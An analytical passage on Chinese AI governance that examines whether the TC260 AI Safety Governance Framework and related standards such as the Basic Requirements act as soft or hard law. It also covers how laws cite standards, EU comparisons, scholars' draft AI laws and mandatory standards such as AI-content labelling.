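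In 2012, Yang Haikun and Zhang Kaijun criticized the idea that "soft law is also law". They warned that the theory rules out judicial remedies for soft law in advance. If officials treat a text as law while courts consider it too soft to enforce or review, the people it applies to must obey it but have nowhere to challenge it.

Much of this dispute is about how broadly to use the word "law", and either usage leads to the same predictions about what companies will do. The objection about remedies holds under both usages. Courts can review administrative normative documents, but a company that lost a filing because its service departed from the Framework would probably struggle to get a court to review the Framework, which is a technical committee's text.

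### The case for soft law in AI, and its defects

Zeng and colleagues argue that hard law alone cannot govern AI because legislation takes too long, regulators lack technical staff, and a general-purpose model has more uses than a statute can list. They say soft law is quicker to make and easier to revise, and lets companies and experts take part. Applying their argument to the Framework is an inference, since they finished the article in December 2023, nine months before version 1.0. The Framework's yearly revisions fit their description of soft law well.

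They start from the definition by Francis Snyder, a scholar of European law, who in 1994 described soft law as rules of conduct that in principle have no legal force but have practical effects. They then consider who made the norm and whether state coercion backs it, and treat the second criterion as decisive. Guidelines and policies from a state body can therefore be soft law, as can an industry association's standards or a company's ethics code. They reject Jiang's broader definition because it blurs the boundary with hard law. If a state body made a legal text and the state can enforce it, they count the whole text as hard law, including its vaguest clauses. The Framework is soft law by this test because no state body enforces it as such.

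They give soft law three functions. It is a "ferryman" that carries norms into hard law, a "touchstone" on which the state can test rules before enacting them, and a supplement that fills gaps in hard law. Their account of European regulation illustrates the first two. The European Union moved from soft law to hard law in stages, publishing ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, proposing the AI Act in 2021 and later adopting it.

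The ferryman claim relies on a broad definition of how soft law becomes hard law. Zeng and colleagues count legal conversion, in which a legislature enacts the norm or a court recognises it as binding, but also conversion "in fact", in which rewards or penalties make an organisation's members comply. Under the second definition, any soft law that people follow under pressure has already become hard law. This makes the claim almost impossible to disprove. It also obscures whether anyone with legal authority decided to impose the duty, which is the distinction that matters most to a company.

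Zeng and colleagues criticise the way China makes AI soft law. They call the country's standards organisations "semi-governmental" and say that ministries lead most standards from the top down, with too little consultation. Drafters tend to discuss a text within their own professional circle and invite public comments on a website only once it is nearly settled, which puts small companies at a disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues also complain that dominant companies write industry standards to suit themselves. Both complaints can be true, since a ministry and a few large companies can write a standard together and show it to others only afterwards. The Framework's list of contributors suggests broad expert involvement but does not show whether small companies had any influence.

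Another defect is poor coordination with the law. China had more than forty national standards on biometrics, and these did not count heart rate as a biometric identifier, although the 2021 rules on car data did.

Most of the soft law that Zeng and colleagues examined also lacks sanctions and supervision. They cite an Arizona State University survey of 634 AI soft-law programmes worldwide, about 60% of which published no enforcement mechanism. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and the AI company Megvii set up ethics committees, but Zeng and colleagues found no published cases or transparency reports from them. Soft law can also be unlawful. In July 2023, sixteen carmakers, including BYD and Tesla, signed a pledge not to disrupt the market with "abnormal prices". Their industry association soon deleted the clause because it conflicted with the spirit of the Anti-Monopoly Law.

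The article goes too far in stating that soft law cannot be a basis for enforcement or judicial discretion. Song Hualin's work on technical standards suggests that a text can guide officials and judges without being a source of law.

Zeng and colleagues' most important warning is that regulators should act only where the law authorises them, and should not use soft law to achieve "hard regulation" while bypassing the normal legislative procedure. This is in tension with their wish to strengthen soft law through certification, audits, rewards and reputational penalties. If a regulator rewards companies that follow a voluntary text and damages the reputation of those that do not, it has gone some way towards the hard regulation they fear.

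### What officials and scholars say about the Framework

Much of the public commentary on the Framework comes from people close to its drafting. Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Research and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the bodies that wrote version 3.0. Staff of both then explained it in China National Radio's *What the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026). Their statements are good evidence of the drafters' intent but weak assessments of the Framework's legality or quality.

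Li Yangchun of the Academy described a three-layer assessment system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. The regulators' reviews and spot checks go beyond advice. Wang Zhiwei of the support centre acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of a model's safeguards. Officials carrying out spot checks today would therefore have few settled tests to apply.

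The CAC also published expert readings of version 2.0 on its website. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang Chenglong, 2025) reports one by Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Wang called the new version a "major leap" because its aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity, stressed the same change. In a passage that Sheehan and Singer quote, Hong wrote that the update had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Both experts praise the document's direction, but in these reports neither discusses what happens to a company that does not follow it.

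Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the Institute for AI Law of China University of Political Science and Law, did address that question in an interview about version 3.0 with the state broadcaster CCTV, *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026). Wen said that the Framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, so companies should meet it first. Wen added that users would trust a company more if it followed the guidance voluntarily. Wen does not work for the drafting bodies, but was explaining the Framework to a television audience and did not examine whether this use of it is lawful.

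Wen's yardstick plausibly explains how the Framework could acquire force, and it also fairly describes what Zeng and colleagues warned against. Whether this is a problem depends largely on how officials use the Framework. Nobody could object to an inspector using it to decide which questions to ask, but a fine for departing from it would meet the same objection as a fine for breaching the Basic Requirements.

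The Framework's vagueness makes this worse for companies. A provider can prove that its model scored 93% on the tests in the Basic Requirements, but not that it has "constantly improved" the model's explainability enough, because nobody has defined how much is enough. This leaves officials more discretion than a strict numerical threshold would.

### Does the guidance become law?

The best Chinese precedent for the ferryman claim is another TC260 standard, the Personal Information Security Specification (GB/T 35273). This recommended national standard took effect in May 2018, three and a half years before the Personal Information Protection Law. At the time, the Cybersecurity Law had only a few general provisions on personal data. The Specification set out a category of sensitive personal information, which included data about young children, and included a provision for companies to assess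 the impact of risky processing. The legislature later put versions of both into the Personal Information Protection Law.

The Cybersecurity Law required companies to obtain consent before collecting personal data and made no exception for contracts. The Specification nevertheless listed exceptions to consent, including one for data needed to perform a contract that the person had asked for. A company that relied on this exception was following a voluntary standard that contradicted the wording of a statute, and it depended on regulators to tolerate this. The 2021 law then made contractual necessity a lawful ground for processing personal data, but it did not adopt the Specification's exception for data needed to keep a product running safely.

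The legislature kept some of what TC260 had tried out and dropped the rest, so the standard seems to have served more as a trial than as a way of carrying rules into law unchanged. The legislature could also draw on foreign models, above all the European Union's data protection regulation, so the fact that the standard came first does not prove that it caused the statute.

Regulators also used the Specification before the statute was passed. In January 2018, before the Specification took effect, CAC officials summoned the payment company Alipay and its credit-scoring affiliate over how they had obtained users' consent. The officials told the companies that their conduct was contrary to the spirit of the new standard. They also invoked the Cybersecurity Law, so they did not rely on the standard alone. Still, the episode shows that regulators can begin judging companies against a voluntary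 TC260 text within weeks of its publication.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn the Framework into binding technical standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States would with comparable guidance. They point out that TC260 published a draft plan of AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and that some standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. Version 1.0 had called for standards and regulations on labelling, but hard law already required labelling before the Framework, and soft law filled in the detail. Zeng and colleagues had already described how platforms such as Zhihu and Douyin wrote labelling rules to comply with the Interim Measures of 2023.

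Risk grading is a clearer test because the Framework itself introduced the five levels. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that TC260's AI safety working group discussed 16 proposed national standards in May 2026. Four months later, TC260 again set out grading principles in an appendix to version 3.0.

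Related documents are also guidance. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that in September 2025 TC260 released a practice guide for grading AI security incidents. Grading an incident means judging harm that has happened or is under way, whereas the Framework grades the risk that an application poses. In January 2026 the committee's secretariat circulated a draft practice guide on the safe use of AI. Its drafters include two large state banks and data centres of the health, education and emergency management authorities. Sectoral bodies of this kind would have to adapt the grading scheme. The secretariat describes such guides as a way to publicise standards and offer practical advice.

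So far, the Framework's grading scheme has led mainly to more soft law. A recommended national standard would give the levels more authority and probably clearer definitions, which would make Wen's yardstick easier to use and fairer to companies. The standard alone would not require anyone to grade a system. If a hospital's supplier rated its chatbot "low" and officials thought the risk was "major", the rating alone would not break any law. A health regulator could change that by writing the levels into its own binding rules.

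## Proposals to connect AI standards with binding law

In a 2021 article on AI standards, Zhang Xin pointed out that that year's rules on car data treat heart rhythm as biometric information, but the national standards do not. Zeng and colleagues repeat the example. They want legislators to take terms and technical measures from existing national standards, because companies already follow those standards.

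They complain that the rules widened the range of biometric data that companies may collect, but the wider definition also gives drivers more protection. Article 9 allows companies to collect biometric data only to make driving safer, and only where there is sufficient need. Because the rules count heart rhythm as biometric data, this restriction covers a sensor that reads a driver's pulse through the steering wheel. It would not have covered the sensor if the regulators had copied the standards' list. Consistent terms are useful, but somebody still has to check that a definition written for engineers suits the purpose of the law.

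### How a law can refer to a standard

In their National Standardization Development Outline of October 2021, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for a system for citing standards in regulations. Li and Cui (2026), both of the China National Institute of Standardization, write in *Theories Interpretation, Operational Mechanisms, and Institutional Prospects of Standards Cited in Regulations* that China still has no systematic way to do this. Legislators now have a guide, GB/T 20000.3-2025, but it is a recommended standard, so they don't have to follow it.

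A direct reference gives the standard's number and title. If it also gives the year, only that edition applies. The rules on radioactive sources cite GB 18871-2002, and a newer edition would not apply until the ministry amended the rules. If the reference omits the year, the latest edition applies automatically. Li and Cui recommend this only where legislators fully trust whatever the standards body may do later. An indirect reference points to a list published elsewhere, which officials can update without amending the law. A general reference covers every standard in a field, as when the Food Safety Law tells businesses to follow food safety standards. A general reference can be combined with a list, but in China it usually is not.

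Li, Che and Chen (2023), in *Research on the Relationship and Model of Referencing Standards*, examined 97 statutes, 199 administrative regulations and 39 sets of departmental rules that refer to standards. All the statutes and all but two of the regulations referred to standards only in general terms, with no list of them, so companies had to work out which standards applied. Only 13 of the 39 sets of departmental rules named the standard.

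How strongly a law refers to a standard matters as much as the form of the reference. Suppose the CAC amended the Interim Measures to refer to the Basic Requirements, which set a 90% pass rate. The table shows what three possible clauses would mean for a company whose model scored 88%.

| Type of reference | Possible clause | Effect at 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Providers must meet GB/T 45654 | The company has broken the Measures |
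| Indicative | Meeting GB/T 45654 is one way to satisfy Article 17 | The company may prove by other means that its assessment was adequate |
| Informative | Providers may consult GB/T 45654 | None by itself |

If a law names a voluntary standard as the only way to comply, that standard becomes compulsory. Li and colleagues therefore want statutes and administrative regulations to refer only to mandatory national standards, with a published list. They would let departmental rules cite recommended (voluntary) standards, preferably as one of several ways to comply.

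Whether the clause specifies the standard's year also matters. If the clause were exclusive and undated, and TC260 raised the pass rate to 95%, a company at 93% would be in breach even though the CAC had not changed its rules. A dated clause would prevent this but might soon be obsolete, since the Basic Requirements went through two versions in fourteen months. A list seems the best compromise, provided that a body with legal authority decides whether to adopt each new edition instead of automatically accepting whatever TC260 publishes.

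### Limited reference and its limits

Tang and Wu start from the gap in the statute and argue that a law should borrow from a standard only what the law's own text needs. They divide what a law can borrow into definitions, methods and conclusions. In their view, the borrowed part gains legal effect only within the scope of the reference, and the status of the rest of the standard does not change.

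Tang and Wu's example is GB/T 43697-2024, the recommended standard on classifying and grading data. Article 21 of the Data Security Law provides for a national system of data classification and grading but does not specify the detailed method. Legal scholars have proposed competing theories, some with three grades and some with four, which Tang and Wu dismiss as guesswork. The standard first sorts data by industry and business use, then assigns one of three grades according to who would be harmed, and how badly, if someone leaked, altered, destroyed or misused the data.

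| Who or what would suffer | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | Ordinary harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core data | Core data | Important data |
| The economy, social order or the public interest | Core data | Important data | General data |
| Only individuals or organisations | General data | General data | General data |

Under their theory, the law could borrow the standard's definition of "important data", its grading method and the resulting grades, but not its definition of "personal information", which a statute already defines. They add three safeguards: legal principles take priority over the standard, authorities review the legality of any borrowed content that affects the public interest or basic rights, and nobody decides a case on the standard alone.

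The theory usefully makes legislators specify exactly what they are borrowing from a standard. But it restricts them less than its name suggests, because the definitions, methods and conclusions it lets them borrow make up most of a standard. In the paper's example, legislators can borrow almost anything except terms that statutes already define.

The grading method is not purely technical either, because it involves a judgement about whose harm counts. If a company leaked a few patients' conversations with a medical chatbot and ruined their lives, the data would still belong to the lowest grade, because only individuals had suffered. That may be a sensible way to set priorities for national security. But the legality review would help only if the reviewers noticed that a "method" contained such a judgement.

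Tang and Wu also recommend the standard because it comes from a third party, which spares lawmakers the charge of being both referee and player. This is hard to accept, because they also write that administrative bodies make standards, and this one came from TC260, whose work the CAC coordinates. They go furthest on criminal law, suggesting that standards could supply the details of offences that a statute leaves open. A person might then go to prison because of a threshold that neither the legislature nor the State Council had approved.

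Li and Cui focus more on procedure. Before a law refers to a standard, they want legislators, ministries, the CAC and standards bodies to discuss what the law needs. During drafting, reviewers would check that the reference is necessary, fits the law's purpose and adds no new duties. Afterwards, companies could ask the authorities to correct a harmful standard or its interpretation, or go to court.

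Li and Cui also discuss standards written to support an existing law. Even if the law never cites the standard, they write, officials come to treat it as the basis for meeting the law's requirements. They do not mention the Basic Requirements, but this describes well how those came to matter in the filing procedure. For such cases, they want the authorities to justify the standard before anyone drafts it, state publicly that it supports a particular law, and publish it early for comment. Companies would then at least know from the start that officials would use a nominally voluntary standard to judge compliance.

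The right to sue over a standard is the weakest part of Li and Cui's proposal. They do not explain which court would hear a complaint, or whether the court could set aside a clause or only decline to apply it. Since the status of standards in judicial review is disputed, such a right would need clearer legislation than they offer.

### Lessons from Europe

The European Union has a developed system of indicative reference. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard" and publishes its details in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirements. A company may use another method, but must show that it meets those requirements. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act applies this system to AI, and the Commission can adopt "common specifications" where harmonised standards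 are inadequate.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* that Chinese standards function in a similar way, and that following a recommended standard can bring a presumption of compliance or favourable evidence in court. The claim about evidence is easier to defend than the one about a presumption, because Li and Cui looked for indicative references in Chinese law and found none. A company that meets GB/T 45654 therefore has useful evidence of compliance, but no general legal presumption of it.

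Zhang and Ji (2024), in *Standardization Paradigm in the EU's AI Act and Its Enlightenment for China*, want a future Chinese AI law to include an "interface" for bringing in standards. They accept that Article 10 of the Standardization Law supports mandatory standards for AI that affects health or life. But they urge caution because the same model may run a household appliance or help control a car, and a strict standard written for one use may not suit another. They prefer recommended standards, which are easier to revise, and would have the law refer to them where compliance needs to be compulsory.

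According to Zhang and Ji, a recommended standard becomes as binding as a mandatory one when a Chinese law tells people to follow it. Their example is the Special Equipment Safety Law, which they read as making a recommended standard for lifts compulsory. In Europe, by contrast, a harmonised standard remains voluntary after a law refers to it. If China linked its laws to standards as Europe does, but without the freedom to comply by other means, it would get more compulsory standards, written under the lighter procedure for voluntary ones.

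*Construction of Artificial Intelligence Standards and Law Synergistic Governance System*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, describes the relation between standards and law as "independent" yet "integrated". It treats law as the main instrument and argues that standards, even mandatory ones, are not a formal source of law. Its proposals include legal references to market-developed standards, a compliance system for AI standards, a national body to manage them, and pilot projects.

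Almost everyone in the debate could accept the phrase "independent yet integrated", so it resolves little of the disagreement. The proposal on market standards is more contentious. Li and Cui warn that when a national law refers to a standard written by an industry association, the companies that wrote it may gain an advantage over their competitors. A dominant AI company could, for example, help write a test that its own model already passes. A national body might guard against this, but only if it were independent of those companies and had the expertise to challenge them.

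*Competition and Harmonization of Standards-based AI Regulatory Regimes* (Gao Qinwei, 2025) compares how the state, the market and partnerships between them shape AI standards in China, the United States and Europe. Gao, an administrative law scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, wants China to coordinate standards with law, the market with government, and domestic standards with international ones. These aims can conflict. For example, the Basic Requirements include risks to "socialist core values", which ties them closely to Chinese law and makes them a poor candidate for an international standard.

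### What the draft AI laws would leave to standards

Scholars have written two full drafts of a Chinese AI law. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the Model AI Law, and China University of Political Science and Law and six other institutions wrote the scholars' draft. In *Artificial Intelligence Law: Necessity and Feasibility* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues, 2024), people involved in both drafts explain them.

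Zhou explains that under version 2.0 of the Model AI Law, a national AI authority would organise the writing of standards on AI ethics, safety and management. The law would also encourage government bodies to buy open-source AI that meets national standards, which would reward compliance without requiring it. Developers and providers would need a licence for activities on a "negative list". Other services would only have to file, once they had enough users. The law would give AI licensing the statutory basis that large-model filing seems to lack.

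The scholars' draft, as Zhang Linghan describes it, sets extra duties for "critical AI", which includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain capability level. The authority would set the grades and update its guidelines as the technology changed. Developers, providers and users who complied could be exempt from administrative and criminal liability.

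That exemption could make standards far more powerful. If passing TC260's tests counted as compliance, the company whose chatbot scored 93% might escape a fine for one of the unsafe answers. Zhang does not say whether it would count. As described, the exemption does not cover civil liability, so the user who took two incompatible medicines could still sue.

Wang and colleagues consider the Model AI Law more centralised and precautionary, and the scholars' draft more flexible. Either draft would leave much of the technical detail to be settled after the law passes. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology recommends in the symposium that the articles be "coarse rather than fine". A general AI law of this kind would probably increase the demand for standards, so its drafters would need to decide what legal effect those standards should have.

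Sun Xiaoxia of Zhejiang University objects to basing an AI law on lists of risks. In *China's AI Legislation* (2026), Sun argues that danger arises when a system's power to act exceeds its judgement, or when either is unsuited to the task. For example, a fluent model that understands little may be harmless in a game but dangerous in a hospital. This is a fair criticism of a test that averages over 31 risks. But Sun would measure judgement by how well a system can reason, explain, transfer knowledge to new settings and correct itself. Regulators would need technical standards for each of these abilities, and the standards would be harder to write than a list of forbidden content.

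The legislature has moved slowly on an AI law. Wang and colleagues report that the State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law, while the legislature's 2024 plan mentioned only projects on AI's "healthy development". In July 2026, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) still described faster legislation as an intention. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws that the Standing Committee passed on 6 November. None was an AI law, though the committee did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

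Legislation for particular sectors may come sooner. In August 2026, the Standing Committee reviewed a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Such a law could refer to standards for a single use of AI, which would avoid much of the problem Zhang and Ji see with general-purpose models.

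### Mandatory standards

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Article 20 directs the state to improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision, but does not require providers to pass any TC260 test. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the amendment as requiring AI ethics standards, risk monitoring and safety assessments, which makes these sound like duties for companies.

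Article 11 matters more for standards because it requires anyone who provides services through a network to take technical and other measures in line with the law and the "mandatory requirements of national standards". Online chatbots are such services, so the article covers a mandatory (GB) standard on AI but not the Basic Requirements, which are only recommended. Under Articles 36 and 37 of the Standardization Law, a company that breaches a mandatory standard also faces legal liability.

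China has used this route for labels on AI-generated content. GB 45438-2025 took effect on 1 September 2025, together with the CAC's measures on labelling. The standard covers labels that people can see or hear, and hidden labels in a file's metadata. For example, the text of a visible label on a picture must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side in height.

Labelling is well suited to a mandatory standard because an inspector can measure the lettering on a label and a company can tell in advance whether it complies. The CAC's measures impose the duty to label, and the standard describes the label. Tang and Wu add that even this standard is binding only on labelling, so a company that labels every picture correctly has not shown that its model is safe.

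The Basic Requirements would be much harder to convert. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats their numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on what AI systems can do. But the thresholds mostly measure unacceptable content rather than dangerous capabilities. Because the 90% rate is an average, a mandatory version would also need separate minimums for the most serious risks, and far more test questions on each to measure it reliably.

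Agents would raise the further difficulty of deciding which actions need a person's approval. A mandatory standard could reasonably require an agent to record its actions and to stop when its user tells it to, since inspectors can test both. But if a hospital's agent may order medicines without asking a doctor, someone has to be liable for its mistakes, and Chinese drafting rules keep legal liability out of standards. The legislature or a health regulator would have to decide when a doctor must approve an order and who is liable if nobody did. The standard could then specify how the agent asks for approval and records the answer.
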